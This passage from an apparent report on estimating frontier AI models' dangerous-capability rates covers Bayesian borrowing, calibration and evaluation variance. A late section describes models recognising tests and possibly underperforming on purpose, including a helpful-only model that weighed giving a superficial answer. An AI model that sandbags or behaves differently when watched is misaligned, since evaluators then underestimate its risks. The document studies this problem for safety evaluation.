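Giving the earlier results a weight of 0 produces an estimate of 8%, a weight of 0.1 produces 20%, and a weight of 1 produces 24%. The 8% comes from the uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure. The estimate is very sensitive to weights near zero. Even a weight of 0.005, which makes the 300 earlier attempts count as 1.5, raises it above 10%.

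The power prior has no term for variation between models. If A3, B2 and B3 had each made 10,000 attempts with the same success rates, a weight of 0.1 would make their combined 30,000 attempts count as 3,000, though these would still come from only three models. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a review of 218 borrowing methods, warns that with a fixed weight a large old data set can dominate even when the new data contradict it.

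Researchers often don't explain how they chose the weight for a trial. Weru and colleagues found that a fixed discount was the most common method among trials that borrowed data from outside, but only a third of all trials using a fixed discount reported how it was chosen. Researchers had tested candidate weights by simulation in two trials and consulted experts in two. For one of the trials that used experts, on HIV treatment in children, they consulted 13 paediatricians before it began.

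A Bayesian can instead treat *w* as unknown and let the new data inform it, but ten attempts would barely change whatever prior the evaluators put on *w*, because the ten failures are only about 1.6 times as probable at a weight of 0 as at a weight of 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *PPD-CPP* that vague priors on the weight can discount the old data too heavily even when the old and new data agree.

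### Modelling the difference between old and new

The commensurate prior, which Brian Hobbs and colleagues introduced in 2011, describes how far the new rate may lie from the old one. On the log-odds scale, the new model's rate follows a bell curve centred on the earlier rate. A very narrow curve gives nearly complete pooling, while with a very wide one the old data hardly affect the result. The statistician puts a prior on the width and updates it using both sets of data.

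A meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior is a prediction for a new study based on several earlier ones. The method assumes that the earlier studies and the new one are exchangeable, and makes the prediction from the earlier studies' estimated average and spread. This is partial pooling in two steps, first with the earlier models and then with the new model's attempts. Evaluators could therefore write down the prior before running the new model.

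These methods are more closely related than their names suggest. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, show that with one earlier study and normally distributed estimates, a MAP prior is the same as a power prior with the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + 2σ²/*s*²)

where σ is the standard deviation between studies and *s* is the standard error of the earlier result. They also point out that a single study contains no information about σ, so the value has to come entirely from the prior.

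Their main example is a trial of the drug ramipril in 20 children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The trial borrowed from observational data on 70 patients. Under its prior for σ, those 70 patients counted as about 26 patients. They would have counted as about 46 with a prior half as wide, and about 13 with one twice as wide.

The class of developer A's models with extended reasoning is one such case, since it contains only A3. If σ is 0.5 in log-odds, the odds of success for two such models typically differ by a factor of about two. The formula then gives a weight of 0.12, so A3's hundred attempts count as 12. They count as 35 if σ is 0.25 and as 3 if σ is 1. With σ at 0.5, even a million attempts would count as only about 14. The table of pooled estimates has no entry for this class because the calculation requires an outside judgement about σ.

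### What happens when old and new results disagree

An ordinary MAP prior can hold on to the old data for too long. In 2014 Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust version, which mixes the MAP prior with a vague one. The statistician chooses a starting weight *q* for the MAP part, and the new data revise it by Bayes's theorem:

revised weight = *qP*₁ / [*qP*₁ + (1 − *q*)*P*₂]

*P*₁ is the probability of the new data under the MAP prior, and *P*₂ is the probability under the vague prior. If the new data would be surprising under the MAP prior, that prior's weight falls.

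A simplified calculation can use the beta curve for the three reasoning models in place of the MAP prior, and a uniform prior as the vague part. Ten failures in ten attempts have a probability of 7% under the beta curve and 9% under the uniform prior. Because these probabilities are so close, a starting weight of 50% on the beta curve falls only to 44%. The estimate is then 14%, compared with 21.5% from the beta curve alone. After thirty straight failures, the weight would be 3% and the estimate 3.5%, while the beta curve alone would still give 17%. The robust prior quickly reduces the influence of the old data once the new results clearly conflict with it, but ten attempts are too few to show a clear conflict.

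Until then, the starting weight determines the estimate. Weru and colleagues report that three of the six trials using this method gave the informative part a weight of 50%, and the other three used 10%, 90% and 95%. For the new model, a weight of 10% gives an estimate of 9%, and a weight of 95% gives 21%.

*Bayesian Borrowing of External Information in Clinical Trials* (Choi, McNeer and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to compare three pooling methods on a planned trial in Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. The plain MAP prior was the most efficient when old and new data were compatible, but the most biased when they strongly conflicted. The robust version performed better under conflict, as did a variant that sets its starting weight by comparing the old and new data. Wang and colleagues' review of the 218 methods concludes that none is best overall. It also warns that methods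 which adjust to the new data can go wrong when those data are unusual by chance, which is a serious concern when there are only ten attempts.

Jesse and colleagues show how much a real trial's result can depend on the pooling method. In anonymised data on systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin, the new drug's advantage over placebo was 1.5 points on a skin score and not statistically significant. Adding 44 placebo patients from an earlier trial by complete pooling raised the advantage to 2.2 points and made it significant. Another method, multi-source exchangeability modelling, gave the 44 patients only as much weight as one patient.

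That method lists every way of sorting the studies into groups with equal averages, calculates how well each sorting fits the data, and averages over all the sortings instead of choosing one. Its users call studies exchangeable only if their averages are equal, a much stronger condition than de Finetti's. A new trial and two earlier ones can be sorted in five ways, while the new model and its six predecessors could be sorted in 877.

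Averaging over possible groupings comes close to using every reference class at once, but someone must still assign each grouping a prior probability. Small samples provide little evidence about which grouping is right. Jesse and colleagues tested this by splitting one group of arthritis patients from a single trial into 48 "current" and 46 "historical" patients. The method gave only about a 50% probability that the two sets had the same average, and it weighted the 46 historical patients as if there were 24.

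None of these methods can correct for a biased choice of earlier studies. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, imagine three earlier trials with control-group response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. A company that drops the third, perhaps citing its age, lowers the average to 17.5% and makes its own drug look better. The remaining trials also agree more closely, so a method that borrows more when trials agree may borrow more from them. Chiam and colleagues find that choosing trials by their results causes bias even when all the earlier trials are exchangeable with the new one.

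Evaluators can at least check how much their estimate depends on the borrowed data. Gu, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials*, recommend repeating the analysis without each source in turn and then with no borrowing, and finding how far the borrowed data would have to shift to reverse the conclusion. In the invented example, leaving out B2 lowers the 21.5% estimate to 17%, and leaving out A3 raises it to 28%. With no borrowing, the evaluators have only ten failures and an upper bound of 26%, so any claim that the new model exceeds the 10% threshold depends entirely on its predecessors' results.

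## Does calibrating many predictions at once remove the problem?

Pooling gives evaluators a rate for one new model. A forecaster who makes thousands of predictions can also compare them with what happened, find groups of cases where the predictions were wrong on average, and correct the predictions for those groups. This doesn't require a single reference class, because the forecaster can check the same predictions against many.

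### What an individual risk could be

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which said that people with mutations like hers have risks of up to 87%. Dawid asks whether a figure about a group can also be one person's risk. The data record only whether each person fell ill, so we can use them to estimate averages over groups but never an individual's own probability.

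Applying a group's rate to an individual raises the reference class problem even when we judge the cases exchangeable. In Dawid's example, Karl is about to take a statistics exam, and we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the students or the exams. We can treat this exam as exchangeable with Karl's other exams and use his failure rate, or treat Karl as exchangeable with the other students and use the failure rate in statistics. Both judgements are reasonable, but the rates will usually differ. Evaluators predicting how a new model will perform on a task have a similar choice between its record on other tasks and other models' record on that task.

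The opposite approach starts with a prediction for each individual, however the forecaster arrived at it, and checks the predictions against group averages. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. Checking only the odd-numbered days exposes the fault, because it rains on all of them or none.

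Dawid therefore asks for calibration on every set of days that someone could pick out using only the information the forecaster had at the time. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must eventually become almost identical. So group averages can nearly determine individual predictions without anyone choosing a reference class.

But this holds only in an endless sequence. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so passing the test doesn't determine the probability of rain tomorrow. No method can guarantee that its forecasts will pass for every possible sequence of weather. The result also depends on the information used, since a forecaster who also knows the wind speed may give different forecasts that are equally valid. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks to discover, though a forecaster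 with a good record deserves some trust on the next case.

### Being right in many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) presents a version that works with finite data. Its motivation was fairness. A lender could be right on average about a disadvantaged group by giving all its members the same low chance of repaying a loan, which would hurt those who were likely to repay.

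Multicalibration, the proposed remedy, requires predictions to be right on average, within some tolerance, in every group of a large collection of groups that can overlap. The full definition also requires this among the members of each group who received the same prediction.

Suppose a predictor for the six earlier models in the invented example uses only the developer and extended reasoning, and must be right on average for each developer and for models with and without extended reasoning. Its predictions must then average 8% for A's models, 20% for B's, 25% for reasoning models and 3% for the rest. This limits its prediction for A3 to between 15% and 24%. If it gave A3 the 8% average for A's models, B2 and B3 would have to average 33.5%, and B1 would need a prediction of −7%. If it gave A3 the 25% average for reasoning models, A1 and A2 would each need −0.5%.

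So the four averages together rule out both of the figures that seemed to conflict, but they don't determine a single replacement. The full definition also applies to the attempts that received A3's prediction, so it allows only 18%, which is again A3's own record.

### Why the corrections come to an end

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm starts by predicting 50% for every case. It then searches for a group where the average prediction is off by more than the tolerance, shifts every prediction in that group by the average error, and searches again. Correcting one group can increase the average error in another, so it isn't obvious that the process ends.

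It ends because each correction reduces the average squared error over all cases. Suppose a group contains a share μ of the cases, and its predictions *f* are too low by Δ on average. With outcomes *y* scored as 1 or 0, adding Δ to each prediction reduces the group's average squared error by

average of (*f* − *y*)² − average of (*f* + Δ − *y*)² = 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ²

The reduction over all cases is therefore μΔ². Predicting 50% every time gives an error of 0.25, and the error can't fall below zero. If every group contains at least 10% of the cases and the algorithm corrects only errors of five points or more, each correction removes at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025 from the error, so there can be at most 1,000 corrections.

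The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so checking a million groups takes about twice as much data as checking a thousand, provided no group is too small.

### Using a disagreement to improve a predictor

Two predictors can both be right on average in every group anyone has checked and still disagree about many individuals. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that the individuals they disagree about form another group to check.

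The cases where the two predictions differ by more than some amount ε, such as five percentage points, fall into two groups, depending on which predictor gives the higher figure. The larger group contains at least half of these cases. Within it, the predictors' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the observed rate. Shifting that predictor's predictions for this group to correct its average makes it more accurate. The repeated corrections must end, for the same reason as before, and they end only when the two predictors rarely disagree by more than ε.

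*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), by Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, distinguishes two problems. The individual reference class problem is the familiar one about a single case. The reference class problem at scale arises when two predictors fit the data equally well but often make substantially different predictions. For example, a hospital might have two such predictors of which patients will need to return, and would send nurses to different people depending on which it used.

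Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness in each prediction shrinks, rather than adds up, when a hospital makes predictions for thousands of patients. With enough data, the hospital can always improve at least one of two predictors that often disagree, so it never has to choose arbitrarily between them. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for each individual prediction.

They also estimate how much data this takes. If each predictor has an average squared error of at most 0.1, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that the corrected predictors will agree to within five points on 95% of patients, it would need about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 patients. These numbers don't depend on how much the hospital records about each patient.

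These figures leave out large constant factors. At the same settings, the bound that Roth and colleagues proved in 2022 allows up to 25,600 rounds, and their explicit guarantee requires about a billion patients for even 90% agreement. Worst-case bounds like these are usually far too pessimistic, but 34,000 patients are not guaranteed to be enough.

### Conditions, and what agreement leaves open

The proof requires data that nobody used to build either predictor, drawn independently and at random from the population the predictors will be used on. The hospital must also accept corrected predictors that may be more complicated than the originals. Roth and colleagues say that conflicts between equally accurate predictors persist in practice because machine learning usually restricts the form a predictor can take.

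Even when all these conditions hold, the predictors may agree on something false. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps half of all days were chosen at random in advance, with rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of the weather could distinguish these possibilities. Even if the second were true, two forecasters who always say 50% would have no reason to change their forecasts unless someone else predicted better.

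Agreement on most cases also does little to help people in the remaining cases. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two corrected predictors still disagree. They answer that so few people are in this position that an institution can send each case to a panel of experts or give the person the benefit of the doubt. That policy is sensible for the institution, but it doesn't establish Kasey's probability.

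Predictions can also be close and still lead to different decisions. Estimates of 8% and 12% differ by four points but fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues extended the procedure so that the predictors also agree on the best action for each individual.

A more basic objection, made by Hu (2024) in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, is that calibrating on more groups helps only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Suppose Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk score that stands for an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with her score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated for race and for age. But the outcome occurs in only 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. Knowing that the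 score is calibrated for race doesn't tell us what it means for Emily, unless race is the right reference class.

Hu adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, because the cases any other predictor got wrong would themselves form a group. This point is weaker, because nobody could have identified such a group beforehand, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only in groups that someone could pick out from the available data. But Emily's sex and age were known, so this restriction doesn't exclude her case. A forecaster can add women to the collection of groups, but another relevant feature may still be missing.

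### Many requests but few models

These papers discuss patients, borrowers and prisoners. None of them applies its results to frontier models, and how well the results would apply there depends on what counts as a case.

Suppose developer A releases its new model and wants to predict which requests it will answer with working attack code. The model is fixed and there are many thousands of requests. One predictor might use the wording of each request, and another might use the user's earlier requests. If the two often disagree, the developer can draw a random sample of requests, have people grade the model's answers, and correct whichever predictor is wrong. Roth and Tolbert's argument applies well here, as it would to a large collection of test tasks drawn at random.

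Rare outcomes make this harder. If one request in a thousand produces attack code, predictions of 0.1% and 4% already agree to within five points, so the developer needs a much finer tolerance. Roth and Tolbert estimate that the data needed for a tolerance of ε grows as 1/ε^3.5 when the initial error stays the same, so a tolerance ten times finer needs about 3,000 times as much data. Users also change their behaviour, and once attackers find a new way of phrasing requests, past requests are no longer a random sample of future ones.

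The argument helps much less when the case is the new model itself. Suppose one predictor uses the average for each developer's models, and another uses the average for models with extended reasoning and the average for models without it. Also suppose the evaluators run the correction procedure with a tolerance of ten points, and fresh attempts by the six earlier models give the same rates as before.

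| Earlier models | Observed rate | Prediction from developer | Prediction from extended reasoning | Developer prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 3% | 8% | 3% | 8% |
| A3 | 18% | 8% | 25% | 18% |
| B1 | 3% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| B2 and B3 | 28.5% | 20% | 25% | 20% |

The predictors differ by more than ten points only on B1 and A3. The largest error is on B1, so the procedure first lowers the developer-based prediction for B1 from 20% to 3%. It then raises the prediction for A3 from 8% to 18% and stops, because no difference now exceeds ten points. Developer A can no longer defend the 8% prediction for its reasoning models, because fresh data contradict it. The predictors now give the new model 18% and 25%, which counts as agreement.

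This is real progress for further attempts by the same six models, but the increase from 8% to 18% for the new model depends entirely on A3. As with pooling, the number of models is the deciding factor. By Roth and Tolbert's rough formula, using the initial error and confidence from their example, agreement to within 20 points on 80% of models would take about 260 models, far more than evaluators have.

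Testing on thousands of tasks doesn't remove the problem. A single change in training can improve performance on all of them at once. So even if a predictor was well calibrated on every kind of task that earlier models attempted, its predictions for the next model could be too low on nearly all of them. Those errors would share one cause, so they wouldn't average out.

New models are also not random draws from the population of old ones, because developers build each one to do things its predecessors couldn't. Roth and colleagues could reassure people like Kasey that their cases are rare enough to get special attention, but every new frontier model may be a case like Kasey's.

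## Which details of a test belong in the description of its result?

In the invented example, all six earlier models attempted the same task under the same conditions. Real evaluators often have to compare results from tests that differed in many ways. A3's 18% is the rate for a particular combination of model version, task, tools, computing budget, prompts, safeguards and the grader that decided what counted as a success. Two results belong in the same class only if the differences between their combinations don't affect the rate, which is Salmon's test for a homogeneous class. The evaluation researchers below don't discuss reference classes, so using their findings to choose one goes beyond what they claim.

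### What one score depends on

A system card is a developer's published report on the tests and risk assessment of a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 contains several cases where a detail of the test changed what the score meant.

Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several checkpoints from the model's training and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against harmful requests. For each test it reported the highest score across the checkpoints. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of a model's ability, but the highest of several scores isn't comparable with a single model's average. If four checkpoints each had a true success rate of 18% and made ten attempts, the highest of their four scores would average about 31%.

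On one long virology test, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Some outside databases limited the model's requests, so it couldn't use them in about 3% of trials. Anthropic attributes the lower score to answers that skipped steps and doesn't think the shortfall matters. But the margin was only 0.01, so the request limits may have kept the score below the threshold.

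The grading set-up also belongs in the description. In Anthropic's audit of the model's behavior, an investigator model plays the user and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic changed the investigator after auditing an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the new investigator makes the scenarios more realistic, but says the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for Mythos 5.

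Adjusting scores by a fixed amount doesn't correct for such differences when a condition affects some models more than others. For example, Anthropic asked models to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. When the models had to train their own prediction software on certain public data, every model's score except Mythos 5's dropped sharply.

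### Estimating the effect of each condition

Splitting the results by every recorded condition would leave almost no results in each class. Evaluators can instead estimate how much each condition matters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a method that AISI developed for this. The method treats results as nested. Repeated attempts belong to an item, such as one question, items belong to subdomains, and subdomains belong to domains such as reasoning or coding. Usually several models attempt the same items.

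The method uses the same kind of log-odds formula as the one that included extended reasoning, with a term for each condition the evaluators want to study. The conditions can include the computing budget, the prompt, the run date, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its text into actions. The full method also gives each item, domain and model its own term, and partially pools these terms within each level.

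Pooling helps most when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a conventional comparison of averages needs 20 to 30 data points per group. They recommend their pooling method for evaluations with fewer than 20, because it uses a low score on one reasoning test to lower the estimate for another.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a short introduction to the method of the same name, describes three trials. For one model with uneven amounts of data across several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the method avoided the inflated differences that conventional statistical tests can produce. When comparing two models, it found differences similar to the conventional ones but gave more detail about their uncertainty. The last trial used four models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the models tended to solve a given task either always or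 never. More reasoning effort improved the results of some models but not others, so an evaluator could not apply a single estimate of its effect to a new model.

The extra precision from pooling depends on the items in a group being exchangeable. If a dangerous task requires a skill that the other tasks in its group don't, pooling will pull the estimate for that task towards an irrelevant average.

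Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, recommends grouping attempts so that those within a group are exchangeable. Evaluators should generally split groups by every factor they vary that may systematically affect performance, though finer groups require more attempts.

Evaluators can get some of the extra attempts they need by cutting ones they would otherwise waste. Pilditch's software stops testing a group once the estimate for that group is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts while changing the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the software requires an interval five times narrower than usual before it stops, because a few rare successes can matter a great deal. None of the nine evaluations had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard,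 which Pilditch tested separately.

### Model, task and scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much such conditions matter on public leaderboards for AI agents. Their main data set has 29,923 attempts by 54 models, using 13 scaffolds, on nine benchmarks. They count a model tested at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They divide the variation in success into ten components, and the table gives seven of them.

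| Source of variation | Standard deviation in log-odds | Effect of one standard deviation on the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 12 times |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 11 times |
| Scaffold's effect on particular tasks | 1.03 | 2.8 times |
| Model's strengths on particular tasks | 0.88 | 2.4 times |
| Scaffold overall | 0.79 | 2.2 times |
| Model overall | 0.78 | 2.2 times |
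| Particular pairings of model and scaffold | 0.36 | 1.4 times |

The tasks matter far more than anything else, so a success rate means little without a description of them. The scaffold seems to matter about as much as the model, but the estimate for the scaffold is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. Hardy and colleagues refitted a version of the analysis repeatedly, leaving out one model each time, and lasting differences between models always accounted for only about 3% of the total variation.

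They then ask how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Reliability here is the share of the variation in models' relative scores that would persist with new tasks and scaffolds. For *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds it is

*M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*))

*M* is the variance between models, *T* the variance from models' strengths on particular tasks, *S* the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and *E* the remaining variance. Adding tasks can't reduce *S*/*k*, just as adding attempts by the same six models couldn't make up for having only six, but it shrinks every other unwanted term. Across the nine benchmarks, even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

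Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone. The scaffold therefore belongs in the description of almost any agent result. These estimates are rough, though, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. If the models on a leaderboard are similar, their ranking will also be unreliable, however good the tasks are.

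These figures are about rankings, but a danger threshold is set on a success rate. A scaffold that doubled every model's odds of success would leave the ranking unchanged but could raise several models above a 10% threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Results that share no models or conditions

Suppose developer A had tested its three models with its own scaffold, and developer B had done the same with a different scaffold. The gap between A's 8% and B's 20%, about 1.06 in log-odds, could then come from the models, the scaffolds or both. If we add any amount to the effect of A's models and subtract it from the effect of A's scaffold, the predicted results stay the same, so more attempts under this arrangement could not separate the two effects.

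A Bayesian program would still give an answer. If its priors for the developer's effect and the scaffold's effect were equally wide, it would attribute half the gap to each, and the even split would come entirely from the priors. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors can steady an estimate that rests on little evidence, but can't provide evidence about how two groups compare when no shared models or conditions connect them. Running A3 with B's scaffold would begin to provide that evidence.

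The leaderboards had a few such connections. Nine of the 54 models appeared on all nine benchmarks. One scaffold appeared on eight of the benchmarks, and another linked the ninth to the rest. The other 11 scaffolds each appeared on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues add that their results can be extended to a new model only if it is exchangeable with those already sampled and evaluators test it under conditions that connect it to the existing results. A new model tested only with its developer's latest scaffold, on tasks that no earlier model attempted, would fail the second requirement.

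### Sensitivity to prompts and settings

Prompts can hide variation within a single model's record. Suppose that A3's hundred attempts had used five prompts, twenty attempts each, with 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9 successes. The total is still 18%. If the prompts made no difference, the standard error of that figure would be 3.8 percentage points. If they are a sample of the prompts that users might write, it is about 8.5 points, and more attempts with the same five prompts would barely reduce it. For a user who knew the best prompt, the relevant rate would be closer to 40%. (The observed 45% is probably somewhat lucky, and partial pooling would lower it.)

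*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) presents a method that can estimate this kind of variation across prompts, even when each prompt has only a few results. The paper usually gives each task its own success probability, but the method can instead give one to each prompt or setting. It assumes that these probabilities follow a mixture of one to four beta distributions, and uses a statistical criterion to choose how many. The fitted mixture describes how the probabilities vary.

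The method was tested on three benchmarks that already had complete results for many prompts, but it was given only some of those results. On average, its error was 46% lower than that of a comparable method that also used only observed successes and failures. With 300 results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the other method. A third method, which also used information about the prompts, did better in some comparisons.

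The same approach can extrapolate from a few attempts to many, which matters when an attacker could keep trying. Tironi and colleagues used ten attempts per task to estimate the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from one to sixty. Their error was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for a simple calculation from observed rates. Counting successes directly worked better once evaluators had as many attempts as they wanted to predict.

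The sensitivity tests varied only prompts, so the method's accuracy for tools or computing budgets is unknown. The method also does not account for differences in question difficulty, so a prompt that happened to get easier questions could look better than it is.

### A trial with people

When the outcome is something a person does with a model's help, the person is also part of the combination. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

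The researchers assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and o3, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. The trial's planners had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because the actual rates were so much lower, the trial had much less power than they intended. Given the rate observed without AI, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

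The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. DNA assembly went less well, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that partially pooled the five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the three central tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). The observed ratio was 0.79, so including information from the individual tasks reversed the direction of the estimate. For a "typical" new task of this kind, the model estimated a ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). That prediction treats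 the new task as exchangeable with the five in the trial, and five tasks provide little information about how much tasks vary.

The trial tested novices working alone, most of them undergraduates, who had a four-hour lesson in using AI. It used models from mid-2025 and separate laboratory tasks, with the equipment and materials supplied. Its results don't show how experts, teams or later models would perform, and Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

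A year later, Anthropic found that its test results for Sonnet 5 were consistent with the model giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' finding, because the models and outcomes differ. But Anthropic relied on automated tests and ran no trial with people for this model, so its conclusion depends on a judgement about how test scores translate into what people can do. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason for caution about that judgement, because the models they tested had scored well on biology benchmarks.

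### Tests that give a model too little

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. If they do too little of it, the rate in the test will be lower than the rate in use.

One of Anthropic's biology tests asks for RNA sequences that will score highly on an unnamed laboratory measurement. The 57 specialists who took the test were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Models got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the short pieces of text they read and write). Outside reviewers of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They put the price of a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. Those figures alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, but including the cost of the model's processor lowers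 it.

Equal spending is one fair standard, but to judge risk, evaluators should match what a capable attacker would spend, which could be far more than either figure. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but wanted Anthropic to increase the budget or show how scores change with it.

Sonnet 5's results suggest that the resources available to a model belong in the description of its result. In a second version of the test, models had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure. Because all three resources changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra computing contributed.

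Unequal elicitation can also create false patterns among earlier models. If evaluators had given the three models that lack extended reasoning a tenth as much compute as the reasoning models, the three models' 3% average might reflect the difference in compute. The reasoning models' 25% would then be weaker evidence of how much extended reasoning adds.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

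A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In its audit of Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios. The model wrote that it might be in a test in about 6% of transcripts, significantly more often than earlier models did, and usually in the most extreme scenarios. This figure counts only the suspicions that the model put into words, so it isn't a measure of how often the model recognised a test.

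Anthropic therefore used two other measures. It looked for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being tested or watched, and it asked the model after each session how likely it was that the session had been artificial. Anthropic then checked how well each measure separated test sessions from real coding sessions inside the company.

Both measures separated real sessions from entirely simulated scenarios, but their results differed on more realistic tests. The model's own ratings could to some extent separate real sessions from tests built out of them, but the internal measure couldn't. The ratings failed to separate real sessions from invented scenarios run in a real coding environment. Anthropic calls the level of recognition concerning, but has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

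A measured rate of dangerous capability could be too low if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would succeed in 18% of real attempts but always fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 6% of test attempts, the measured rate is 16.9%, which is a small error. If it recognises 60%, the measured rate is 7.2%, which puts the model below a 10% threshold. Running more test attempts would make the 7.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 18%.

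Anthropic looked for this kind of deliberate underperformance in some of its dangerous-capability tests and found no sign that it affected the results. In the clearest case, a helpful-only version of Sonnet 5 considered giving a superficial answer, noted that it was probably in a test, and then decided to make a more serious attempt. Anthropic describes the check as lightweight. It relied on reading transcripts, so it could miss underperformance that the model didn't write about.

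Building tests from real sessions seems to make them harder to recognise, at least by the internal measure. But Anthropic points out that some high-stakes situations may have no real sessions to build on. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would behave during an attack on a power plant may have to invent the scenario.

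## How well have earlier models predicted later ones?

Pooling averages earlier models' rates, so its estimate is too low if each model is better than the last. Forecasters can instead fit a trend to the earlier models and extend it to the new one. Researchers have checked some of these trends against later models, mostly for capabilities (what a model can do). They have less evidence about tendencies (what a model does when it could act in several ways).

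### From an average to a trend

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Around 2020, researchers found that language models' error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as training compute grows. The simplest version is a power law:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the training compute, usually counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to existing models. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11%.

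Evaluators need success rates on tasks, which can't rise above 100%. Researchers therefore often use an S-shaped curve:

score = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + β log₁₀ *C*)))

Here *y*₀ is the score with very little compute, *L* is the most that compute can add, and β controls how quickly the score rises. If *y*₀ is 0 and *L* is 1, the log-odds of success rise by β each time compute grows tenfold, so a forecaster can fit a straight line to the earlier models' log-odds.

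Suppose that in the invented example, developer A released A1, A2 and A3 in that order, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, and the new model used ten times as much as A3. The success rates of A1, A2 and A3 were 2%, 4% and 18%. The line through them gives 38% for the new model, which is about twice A3's rate and higher than all four class averages.

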